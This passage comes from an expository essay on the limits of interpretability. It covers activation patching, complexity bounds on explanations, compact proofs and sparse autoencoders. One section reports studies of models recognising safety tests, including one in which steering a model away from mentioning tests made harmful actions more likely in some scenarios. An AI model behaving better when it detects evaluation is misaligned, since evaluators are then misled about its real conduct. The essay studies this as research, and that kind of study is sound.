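Luo and colleagues instead repair activations after an intervention. They trained a diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images by removing noise, on their billion recorded activations. They add noise to an altered activation, and the diffusion model removes it, producing a more natural activation. They tested this on *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its output towards a topic. One steered model got stuck repeating "the determination of the method for". After the repair, it wrote a coherent sentence on the intended topic, scientific testing. But the repair also changes the activation, so a researcher running a causal test no longer knows exactly which change produced the result. Fluent text also doesn't show that the network used its normal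 mechanism.

A less demanding option is to flag suspicious patches. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, fits a bell-shaped distribution to each component's normal activations and flags any patched activation more than 2 units from the centre, with distance scaled by how much the activations normally vary. That cutoff makes sense for a single number, but in 1,000 dimensions a typical draw from such a distribution is about √1000, or 32, units from the centre. Without some rescaling, the check would flag nearly everything, including natural activations.

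### Models that recognise a test

An observer can also influence a language model through the prompt. If a prompt looks like a safety test, the model may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

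In their own study of six open models, a single direction in the activations at each model's best layer separated test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But when another model graded the answers to 1,000 test prompts, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model had noticed a test. How test-like a prompt looked in the activations also barely predicted whether the answer would mention testing. An evaluator who only reads the answers could therefore miss most of this internal signal.

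It is less clear whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour much. According to *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from such remarks, harmful actions became more likely in some scenarios. Steering can also push activations into unnatural states, which could partly explain this result.

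The model responds to the words in its prompt, and the same words have the same effect whether an evaluator or a customer writes them, so none of this resembles the photon in Heisenberg's microscope. More realistic tests would reduce the problem, though they may be hard to write.

An interpretability measure can also lose its value once developers train a model against it, because training may improve the score without changing the behaviour the score was meant to reveal.

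### Specific changes and natural ones

Patching does involve a trade-off that looks more like an uncertainty principle. If a researcher replaces all of a layer's activations, at every position in the text, with those from another prompt, the new activations are a combination that the network produces naturally. But the rest of the run then reproduces the other prompt's output, so she learns nothing about which activation mattered. Replacing a single neuron's activation is much more specific, but it can create a combination of activations that the network never produces naturally.

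Grant and colleagues prove part of this. If the natural activations form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside, then at least one patch of individual coordinates will leave the region unless it is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Because of this exception, no minimum disturbance applies to every network. Where activations vary independently, a researcher can replace one at a time and always get a natural combination. The theorem also doesn't establish how far outside the region a patch will land or whether that would mislead anyone.

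Even with a bad patch, the researcher loses no information, since she still has the original network and can compare every activation before and after the change. It is harder to make sure that a patch that looks harmless on the prompts she tried has no hidden effect on others. Grant and colleagues note that this would require testing every possible context, which is infeasible in practice. There would be just as many contexts to test even if looking at a network never disturbed it.

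## Can a large network have a short and exact explanation?

Nobody can test a network on every possible input, so a researcher would like a description that is short enough to read and still gives the network's answer in every case. Whether such a description exists depends on how much pattern there is in the network's answers, not on the researcher's instruments. Mathematicians have been able to define this amount of pattern since the 1960s.

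### Counting the short programs

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Checking whether a list of a million digits contains an even number of ones has a low complexity, because a very short program can do it. A table of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. Switching programming languages changes K(f) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on f, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length. No program can work out K(f) for every f, but the length of any program that computes f is an upper limit.

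Most functions are complex, simply because there are so few short programs. There is one empty program, two programs of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. The number of programs with at most k bits is therefore

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1

Each program computes at most one function, so programs of at most k bits can explain at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions. The same limit applies to explanations in English, as long as each text specifies a single function.

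Suppose a bank approves or rejects loans using ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to fill in the form, and a rule can approve or reject each one, so there are 2^1024 possible rules. There are fewer than 2^501 explanations of up to 500 bits, or about 70 characters of plain text. Fewer than one in 2^523 rules therefore has an exact explanation that short.

Even if we allow some mistakes, short explanations cover very few of the rules. Suppose an explanation may be wrong for 10% of the forms, or at most 102. Each explanation then covers the fewer than 2^481 rules that differ from it in up to 102 places. (The standard estimate is 2^(1024·H), where H, about 0.469, is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time.) Together, the explanations cover fewer than 2^501 × 2^481 = 2^982 rules, which is a fraction below 2^−42, or less than one rule in four trillion.

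These numbers cover all possible rules, most of which look random and would be useless to a bank. They don't show which rules training tends to produce.

### Rao's theorems

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) bases a theory of explanation on Kolmogorov complexity, K. It defines an explanation as a second function g that imitates the network f, and counts g as simple if K(g) is below some threshold. The theory compares only the outputs of f and g, not their inner steps.

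His complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then g and f disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so the shortest program for f could not be longer. The theorem holds for every network, but it guarantees only one wrong answer among all possible inputs.

Rao also claims that a simpler explanation always has some average error over the inputs that occur in practice. This can be false when some possible inputs never occur. Suppose the bank's customers only ever fill in the form in 100 of the 1,024 possible ways, and the rule rejects all 100 but answers the other 924 by coin flips fixed in advance. The rule's complexity is then around 924 bits, but "always reject" agrees with it on every application the bank will ever receive. To prove the claim, Rao argues that a short correction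 would recover f from a simpler function that matches it on the data. In this example the correction has to contain all 924 coin flips, so it is about as long as a description of f itself.

The exception matters because real inputs are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A network may respond to the rest in complicated ways that no user sees, and an explanation could leave those responses out. Still, ignoring every unusual input would be risky, since attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs.

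A random function of n yes-or-no inputs is also unlikely to have a short, accurate explanation, but Rao's theorem about this is too strong. It states that, with high probability, every explanation shorter than about 2^n − n bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. However, one can list the first three quarters of the function's table and give all the remaining inputs whichever answer is more common among them. This takes about three quarters of 2^n bits and is wrong on at most an eighth of the inputs. Rao's calculation supports his claim only for explanations of up to about 0.18 × 2^n bits.

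### Smooth functions and small neighbourhoods

Many networks take continuous inputs, such as brightness or temperature, so Rao also studies functions whose outputs can't change too fast. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if moving the input by a distance s changes the output by at most L·s. Suppose there are d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and an error of δ is acceptable. Divide the input space into a grid with m cells along each side, and record the function's value at the centre of every cell. No point is more than √d/(2m) from the centre of its cell, so the recorded value is off by at most

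L√d/(2m)

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two inputs need 8 × 8 = 64 cells, and ten inputs need 16^10, or about 1.1 trillion.

That calculation shows that a table of this size is long enough, but a shorter explanation might also work. Rao therefore adds a lower bound: an explanation of k bits has a worst-case error of at least some constant times L·2^(−k/d). This can't hold for every smooth function, because a constant function is also L-Lipschitz and has a very short exact explanation. The bound is also weak. Solving it for k gives roughly d·log₂(L/δ), which is 33 bits for the ten inputs above, compared with a trillion cells in the table. It therefore doesn't confirm exponential growth with the number of inputs, although Rao says it does.

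A different argument shows that the growth is real for some functions. Dividing each of the ten inputs into five parts gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million, cells. Suppose the middle of each cell has either a small peak of height 0.1 or a dip of the same depth, chosen independently. Every function built this way is 1-Lipschitz, and any two of them differ by 0.2 somewhere, so no explanation with an error below 0.1 fits both. Since there is one choice per cell, the counting bound implies that some of these functions need at least as many bits as there are cells. This is a worst-case result, and a trained network could be much smoother or have its bumps in a regular pattern.

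Rao also has a more hopeful result, in which the exponent depends on the dimension of the region the data occupy. If the inputs have 1,000 dimensions but real data lie on a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

An explanation can also be *local*, meaning that it only has to match the network near one particular input. Any explanation of the whole function also works locally, so local explanations never need to be longer than global ones. Rao makes the much stronger claim that, for a neighbourhood of radius r, the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ, however many inputs there are. He proves this for r up to δ/L, which is 0.1 in the example above. Within that distance the output can't change by more than δ, so a single number is enough, and the explanation amounts to "the output stays about the same here". For larger neighbourhoods, he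 cuts the region into small pieces and uses a program that looks up a value for each piece, but he doesn't count the bits needed to store the values.

### A trilemma for regulators

Rao argues from these theorems that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Regulators would have to limit model complexity, accept some error, or give up on explanations that people can understand. He suggests that the EU's AI Act may run into this problem because it requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and transparent enough for users to interpret their output.

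The argument works only if the error becomes serious as models become more complex, and the theorem he relies on doesn't establish that. Its lower bound on the worst-case error is the smallest amount by which any output could change, which is one wrong answer for a yes-or-no classifier and zero for continuous outputs. For example, a network could compute a simple formula and then add either nothing or one millionth, depending on a coin flip fixed in advance for each input. With enough inputs, the network's complexity can be as large as we like, but the formula is never off by more than a millionth.

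A weaker version of the trilemma still holds. The counting bound guarantees that if regulators permitted every possible function, almost none of those functions would have a short explanation that was even roughly accurate. Rao's theorems don't settle whether useful AI systems are like those functions. Regulators would also find it hard to tell whether a given requirement was feasible, because they can't compute K(f). Rao suggests using the number of nodes in a decision tree or the number of weights in a network instead, but these only give upper limits on K(f).

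### The quadrilemma

Rao's main theorems don't include how well the network performs its task. Suzuki and Wang (2026) include this in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, where they argue that four conditions can't all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is simple enough for people to understand. They call this a quadrilemma. Nobody has a good mathematical definition of "simple enough to understand", so they use length instead, reasoning that an understandable explanation must at least be short.

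The AI receives an input x, such as a question, and gives each possible answer y a probability Q(y|x). Suzuki and Wang measure its performance by the *log-perplexity* of the true answer, −log₂ Q(y|x). If the AI gives the true answer a probability of 1/8, its log-perplexity is 3 bits, and if it is certain of the true answer, 0 bits. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate every probability Q(y|x) to any precision. Finally, C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer y when given x. If ℓ is the length of a completely faithful explanation in bits, then

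−log₂ Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where the constant c is the same for every AI, question and answer. Apart from the small terms, log-perplexity plus explanation length is at least the complexity of the answer. The inequality also holds on average over questions and answers.

To prove it, Suzuki and Wang build a program that produces the answer y. The program contains the explanation, so it can recover all the probabilities. It then uses a standard code that gives likely answers short code words and unlikely answers long ones, so y takes about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code word together are enough to produce y, so they can't be shorter than the shortest program that produces it. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

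What this requires in practice depends on why an answer is complex. Suppose the true answer to one question is a new string of 1,000 coin flips each time someone asks, while the true answer to another is always the same patternless 1,000-bit string.

| True answer | Average complexity of the answer | Lowest average log-perplexity | Shortest faithful explanation of the best AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new coin flips each time | About 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | A few words: every string is equally likely |
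| One fixed string without a pattern | About 1,000 bits | 0 bits | About 1,000 bits |

The answers are equally complex in both cases, but only the fixed string requires a long explanation. An AI that has learned to expect coin flips performs as well as any AI could, and one sentence describes it exactly. So "good performance" in the quadrilemma has to mean low log-perplexity, which isn't always the same as performing as well as possible. Suzuki and Wang consider the worry that log-perplexity might account for nearly all of the complexity, so no long explanation is needed. They reply that this is not true in general, and the fixed string is a counterexample. It is unknown how far it is true of ordinary human writing.

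The inequality closely resembles the entropic uncertainty relation of Maassen and Uffink, in which the sum of two entropies of one signal has a minimum. Here too the two quantities can belong to one object, since an AI has both a log-perplexity and a shortest faithful explanation. But Maassen and Uffink's minimum can be calculated from the two descriptions being compared, whereas the minimum here depends on the environment, and there is no general way to compute it. If the true answers are simple, the minimum is close to zero, and an AI can be both accurate and easy to describe.

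### How long would the explanation have to be?

For a single question, the bound is low. C(y|x) is never much larger than the length of the answer, because a program can just contain the answer. If a chatbot replies with one paragraph, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than that paragraph.

We can get a large bound for the whole model by treating many questions as one long question. Suppose a model correctly and confidently answers a million unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether each of a million people was born on an even day of the month. If the answers have no pattern, an exact explanation of the model needs about a million bits, or roughly 30,000 words. Language models store many unrelated facts, so some bound of this kind must apply to them.

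A large network with no short and exact explanation may still be understandable. A dictionary is long and has few patterns that would shorten it, but people use one without difficulty because they can look up the entry they need. Suzuki and Wang assume that an explanation too long to read can't be understood, whatever it contains. They discuss long explanations with a regular structure, such as "01" repeated a million times, and point out that a regular text always has a shorter equivalent, but this doesn't apply to a dictionary, which has little regularity.

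They also calculate that someone reading 238 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at only 4 bits each, takes up 28 billion bits, or seven years of reading. For memorising, they cite the world record for digits of pi, which is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. These limits rule out the list of weights as an explanation, but not a shorter exact description, because the size of the weights is only an upper limit on the complexity of what the model does.

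Suzuki and Wang acknowledge two main limitations of their theorem. It covers only completely faithful explanations, so it does not apply to one that gets every probability right to within a thousandth. They leave such approximations to future work. The theorem also ignores computing time, so an explanation counts as short even if using it would take a billion years. They add that the quadrilemma would not be a problem if a short program could produce the right answers. They doubt that such a program exists, because nobody managed to generate good text before large language models, but they call this a hypothesis.

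The theorem is about outputs, but it can also cover inner steps. Suzuki and Wang note that one can add the network's internal values to its output and apply the same inequality to the combination. Based on these results, they recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and designing regulation on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete.

### Trained networks with short descriptions

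Some trained networks, which are not random choices from all possible functions, have very short exact descriptions. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied a small network that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it keeps the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. The network has roughly 200,000 weights and 12,769 possible input pairs. Once it gets every pair right, that one-line rule describes its answers exactly.

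Nanda and colleagues found that the network uses sines and cosines to represent each number as positions on several circles. It then adds the angles using trigonometric identities and gets the remainder from the result. A description of these steps takes more than one line and only approximately matches the activations, but it is far shorter than the list of weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls a match in outputs *behavioural faithfulness* and a match in the inner steps *explanatory faithfulness*. The one-line rule for modular addition is faithful only in the behavioural sense, because the network follows different steps to reach the same outputs.

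Some networks have another short description: the recipe for making them. Training is a computation, so the code, the data and the random starting point determine the weights, as long as the machine always does its arithmetic in the same order. If a few lines of code can generate the data, as with modular addition, the recipe is tiny. AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, needed the rules of the game and a training program but no records of human games. The recipe for a large language model is usually longer than the weights themselves, because it includes the training text.

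Even a very short training recipe doesn't explain how the network works. To find out what the network would do, someone would have to carry out the training and run the result, and they would end up with the same list of weights as before. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar point about zip files, which are shorter than the originals but usually no easier to understand. They hold that understanding something involves compressing it, but that only certain compressions help a person understand. A network therefore needs low Kolmogorov complexity to have a short exact explanation, but low complexity doesn't guarantee a useful one.

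### Measuring explanations by the length of a proof

The training recipe scores well on Kolmogorov's measure because that measure ignores the computation needed to run a program. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) used a measure that includes computation. They turned explanations of a network into proofs that its accuracy is at least a certain level. They then compared each proof's length, measured by the computation it takes, with how close the guaranteed accuracy came to the true accuracy.

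Their networks were small transformers, the design behind most language models, trained to output the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the network on every list and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the network, but the proof quickly becomes too long as the lists grow. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million lists of four and more than 10^18 lists of ten. A shorter proof must use facts about the mechanism. For example, if the network always gives most weight to the largest number and then copies it, a proof can check how it treats individual numbers and pairs instead of whole lists.

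Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism. When that understanding was more faithful, the guaranteed accuracy was closer to the true accuracy.

The main difficulty was "compounding structureless errors." The tables of weights came close to a simple pattern, but the small remaining differences looked like noise. A short proof can't check these differences one at a time, so it has to use worst-case bounds for them. Those bounds add up from step to step until the guarantee is much weaker than the network's real performance. The differences may be harmless, but proving that can take almost as much work as checking every input. This is a practical version of the problem with random functions, since noise has no short exact description. The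 evidence comes from particular proofs, though, and better ones may exist.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) extended the method to other small networks, which had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get any useful guarantee using only earlier explanations of the same kind of network, so the proof also tested which explanation captured more of the mechanism.

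In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) studied the non-linear layer of networks that do modular addition. This layer is hard to explain briefly because each neuron seems to need its own check. They found that the neurons together approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, so one formula can describe many neurons at once. All of these tasks have exact rules that the researchers knew beforehand, which makes them much easier cases than a language model.

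### Can anyone summarise a terabyte?

For the largest models, the disagreement is mostly about how much pattern there is to find. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers want a detailed description of a huge model that is also short enough for a person to hold in mind. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and the essay argues that an explanation of less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, is unlikely to capture what the model does. If one could, a far smaller model might do the same job. The essay also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for recognising a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago.

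The essay is almost certainly right that a kilobyte is too small for an exact explanation, since 8,000 bits can't fully describe a model that stores a million unrelated facts. But the size of the weights is a poor guide to how long an exact explanation has to be, as the modular addition network shows. The essay also notes that models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes entire layers, which suggests that a good part of the file is redundant. Hinton's point is that nobody had found simple rules. Such rules might not exist, or they might exist but take a great deal of computation to find.

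A one-paragraph explanation of a whole network is also a strange goal, since nobody expects one for human anatomy. Researchers could instead explain one behaviour of a model at a time, much as a surgeon can understand a knee without having the rest of the body in mind, but they would need some way to know that the rest of the model doesn't interfere.

The essay's argument about rare cases is harder to answer. The essay claims that much of a model's complexity handles situations where no simple rule works, and that these are often the situations where things go wrong. A short explanation can be right on average and still miss them. Researchers can devote part of the explanation to dangerous cases, but only after finding out which cases are dangerous.

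AI Frontiers also cites a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, carried out one task. They found a group of components that seemed responsible, but these performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. The study shows that the methods of the time were slow and incomplete, but a better explanation may still exist. The essay recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule. Because this approach accepts approximate explanations, neither the complexity gap nor the quadrilemma rules it out.

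In *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, Cheng (2026) makes the much stronger claim that the valuable part of a language model is the part that readable rules can't express. Cheng argues that if a complete set of such rules could describe everything a language model does, the rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist.

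Cheng treats all possible rules as if they were no better than the ones people wrote. The expert systems of the 1980s contained only the rules that specialists could put into words and programmers had time to enter. Their failure shows that this way of collecting rules was inadequate, but not that rules found in another way, such as by studying a trained network, would be equally weak. Every language model already consists of a complete set of discrete rules, its program and its list of weights, so a set of rules can be as capable as the model. These rules are unreadable mainly because there are so many of them. The thesis therefore needs a lower bound on the length of any equivalent set of rules, and Cheng doesn't give one.

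Cheng also argues that separate if-then rules can't capture quantities that all depend continuously on each other, so length isn't the real obstacle. His example is Ding, a cook in an old Chinese story who carves an ox perfectly. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, and so on. But equations can capture such quantities. Newton's law of gravitation takes one line, and it describes planets that all pull on each other continuously.

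People might be able to describe some of a language model's valuable abilities even if Cheng were right that some part of every model can't be described. The modular addition network has exactly one useful ability, and a person can describe it completely. Cheng himself thinks interpretability research is worth doing because it can uncover dangerous blind spots and give a partial understanding of causes.

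Ayonrinde and Jaburi take nearly the opposite view. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that allow neural networks to generalise, meaning to handle inputs not in their training data. They argue that unless this is true, explaining networks through their internal mechanisms could not succeed. In their account, a network can generalise only by picking up regularities in its data, and anything with regularities has a shorter description. A network trained on random labels can memorise them but has no regularities to generalise from.

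That is a good reason to expect some compression, but it doesn't show that the result will be short enough to read or in a form that a person can follow. A model might compress its training text a thousandfold and still be far too long to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture, and they accept that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of unreliable shortcuts.

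The conjecture is compatible with the theorems about length because it covers only the algorithms that generalise. A language model could need billions of bits for the facts it has stored and still use procedures that people can understand. Modular addition is encouraging, but people already knew a short rule for that task before training began. A better test would be an ability for which nobody has written down a good set of rules, such as recognising sarcasm.

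## Splitting activations into a few features

To describe how a network recognises sarcasm, researchers need to know what its activations represent. Looking at neurons one at a time rarely helps, because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Most current methods instead write a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. Some limits on such sums provably hold for every possible list of features. Other problems come from current ways of finding the features, and better methods could remove them.

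### Superposition

A layer with n neurons has at most n directions at right angles to each other. In *superposition*, the layer stores more than n features, along directions that overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives an example small enough to check by hand.

A single neuron can store two features, A and B, each either present (1) or absent (0), with an activation of A − B. A simple decoder takes a positive activation to mean A and a negative one to mean B. This works except when both features are present, because they cancel and both seem absent. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, both are present only 0.25% of the time, and the decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance in each. It does better the rarer the features are. A *linear* decoder, which can only multiply the activation by one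 constant and add another, never accounts for more than half of the variance in each, however rare the features are. A researcher whose linear test fails to find a feature therefore can't conclude that it is missing from the network.

A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition either. Two features can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but rotating the coordinates separates them perfectly.

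### How a sparse autoencoder works

A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that tries to undo the mixing. It turns a layer's activations h into a much longer list of feature values z, and then turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of the table W_d is the direction of one feature. Together, these columns form the *dictionary*. Training adjusts both tables and the constants to minimise

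‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The sum penalizes active features, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With a larger λ, the autoencoder uses fewer features and usually reconstructs the activations less accurately.

GPT-2 passes 768 numbers from layer to layer for each word, and one of its autoencoders has 24,576 features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that an average of 74.4 of these features were active at once at layer 6. A person then has about 74 labelled features to read, on average, instead of 768 unlabelled numbers.

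Training with the penalty causes some error even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose one feature is active with a true value of 1, and the autoencoder has the correct unit-length direction for it. The loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, so if λ is 0.2, the feature's estimated value is 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs avoid this error by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values.

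A *transcoder* has the same structure but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it is a stand-in for the layer's computation.

### Sparse in neurons or sparse in features

Suppose for now that a layer has exactly as many features as neurons, and that the feature directions are at right angles to each other. We can then write an activation as a list of neuron values or as a list of feature values. The *coherence* μ of the two sets of directions, written c in the entropy bound for signals, is the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between a neuron's direction and a feature's, with every direction scaled to length 1.

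Scale the activation to length 1 as well, and suppose that it has S active neurons with values a_i and T active features with values c_j. Its inner product with itself is then

1 = Σ a_i c_j ⟨neuron i, feature j⟩ ≤ μ · Σ|a_i| · Σ|c_j| ≤ μ √(S·T)

The last step uses the fact that S numbers whose squares add up to 1 have absolute values that add up to at most √S. So S·T is at least 1/μ². For pulses and pure tones, this is the Donoho–Stark bound. The average of two numbers is never below the square root of their product, which gives

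S + T ≥ 2/μ

A *Hadamard rotation* of 1024 dimensions is a table in which every entry is +1/32 or −1/32. Suppose this rotation relates the features to the neurons, with neuron values taken before ReLU so that they can be negative. Then μ is 1/32, and the number of active neurons plus the number of active features is at least 64 for every activation. An activation with 32 active neurons and 32 active features reaches this minimum. An activation with just one active feature involves all 1024 neurons.

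This is a true uncertainty principle because it is proven and bounds two quantities of the same activation. It also explains why a layer can look tangled neuron by neuron but have a simple description in features. But interpreting the layer doesn't require both descriptions to be short. The bound also depends on how the network arranges its features. If one feature lies exactly along a neuron, μ is 1 and the bound only requires at least two active entries in total across the two descriptions.

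### How many active features can a code have?

With more features than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. Lloyd Welch's bound of 1974 gives the smallest possible value of the largest overlap between any two of N directions in n dimensions:

μ ≥ √((N − n)/(n(N − 1)))

The proof starts from a table of the overlaps between all pairs of directions, with 1s on the diagonal for each direction's overlap with itself. The table's eigenvalues add up to N, and at most n of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least N²/n. The squares of all the overlaps in the table have the same sum. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, N(N − 1), shows that the average squared overlap between different directions is at least the expression under the square root. The largest squared overlap is at least as big as this average, which gives the bound.

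For 24,576 features in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.0355, so the directions can all be within about 2 degrees of a right angle. Even overlaps this small add up when many features are active.

Suppose two different codes, each with k active features, produce the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives up to 2k directions that, with non-zero coefficients, add up to zero. The others have to cancel the direction with the largest coefficient, and each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it. Hence 2k − 1 has to be at least 1/μ. The code is therefore unique whenever

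k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

With μ = 0.0355, the right-hand side is 14.6, so this condition can guarantee a unique code for at most 14 active features, even with the best-spaced dictionary of this size. The GPT-2 autoencoder uses about 74.

But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. The proof allows for a worst case that may never happen, where every overlap is as large as the largest one and their effects all add up. In a random dictionary, any 768 directions are almost certain to be *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. If they are, two different codes with up to 384 active features each can't produce the same activation. This guarantee can't extend to 385 features, because any 769 directions in 768 dimensions are linearly dependent. Every dictionary with more than 768 directions therefore has some activation with two different codes of at most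 385 features each.

A unique code may still be hard to find, since there are about 10^217 ways to choose 74 features from 24,576. *Compressed sensing*, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements, gives a practical method for random dictionaries. Emmanuel Candès and colleagues showed in 2006 that the sparse code is almost certain to be the one with the smallest sum of absolute values among all codes that reproduce the activation, provided n is at least some constant times k·log(N/k). For 74 active features out of 24,576, k·log(N/k) is about 430 using natural logarithms, so a width of 768 is of the right order, but whether it is enough depends on the constant. Trained dictionaries are not random, and closely related features may point in similar directions.

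Wide spacing between feature directions does not by itself guarantee that a decoder can recover the features. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They are as far apart as three directions can be, but they add up to zero, so the activation is the same when all three features are equally active as when none is, and no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

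The limits are tighter if the decoder must be linear. According to Shi and colleagues, Garg and colleagues proved in 2026 that a single linear decoder that works for every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². The proof covers only k up to about the logarithm of N, and a decoder that is accurate on average could need less width.

All these results assume the decoder already has the right dictionary. For a trained network, researchers have to learn the dictionary from activations, and different training runs produce different dictionaries.

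### An error that no dictionary can avoid

A unique code is of little use if the sum of its few features is far from the activation. For activations without any pattern, a counting argument gives a minimum error that applies to every dictionary.

Any 74 directions span a 74-dimensional slice of a 768-dimensional space, and a given slice contains on average only 74/768, or about 10%, of a random activation's squared length. The autoencoder can do much better because it can use the best of the 10^217 available slices for each activation. But the chance that a given slice captures at least 85% of a random activation's squared length is below 10^−237, so the chance that any of the 10^217 slices does is below 10^−20. Almost every random activation therefore has at least 15% of its squared length left over.

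No training method can avoid this trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness. Allowing more active features lowers the minimum error, which reaches zero when all 768 dimensions are available. But like the result for random functions, this limit applies to data with no pattern. If a network's activations are sums of 74 features from a fixed list, a dictionary with that list reproduces them exactly. Whether trained networks' activations have this structure is an empirical question.

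### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to use its features to compute new ones, and this takes more neurons than storing them. If only a fixed number of features are active at a time, n neurons can store exponentially many features. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that n neurons can compute far fewer.

Their argument also relies on counting. If a layer receives 1,000 features and has to output them in a new order, there are 1000! possible orders, so a design that can be set to produce any of them needs at least log₂(1000!), or about 8,530, bits of weights. For m features, the number of bits grows like m·log m. A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, and if each weight holds a constant number of bits, n has to grow at least as fast as √(m log m). This means n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features.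 The same bound applies when each output feature indicates whether two particular input features are both present. It holds for any activation function, and for networks that get a fixed fraction of the test inputs wrong, as long as that fraction is below half.

Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to this limit. It assigns each output a random group of neurons and sends that output's two inputs to the group. The neurons stay active only if both inputs are active, and later steps average out the interference between groups.

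This theorem is fairly good news for someone trying to explain a network, because it limits how many features there are to explain. But it applies only to designs that can be set to compute any task in a large family, so a network built for one task may need fewer neurons. As Shi and colleagues point out, Hänni and colleagues designed a network that makes every pairwise combination of d features available, about d²/2 in total, with a width that grows only like √d apart from logarithmic factors. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the set of combinations is fixed in advance. Such formulas are also a poor guide to networks of realistic size. For a related design, the width grows like the eighth power of log d, which is about 25 billion for a million features.

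It is less clear how often training produces this kind of computation. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons that seemed to apply ReLU separately to 100 features. Its advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues removed an accidental mixing of the features from the task. In a later version without the mixing, a network trained to minimise the squared error handled half of the features and dropped the rest. When training instead minimised the fourth power of the error, which gives more weight to large errors, the network handled all the features and spread each one over 5 to 7 neurons.

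A low average error can also be misleading. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a layer can have an expected error rate below 10^−21, averaged over the operations it performs, and still fail on most inputs. Having fewer neurons than features doesn't show that a layer computes in superposition, because it is also compatible with several other mechanisms.

### Errors in trained dictionaries

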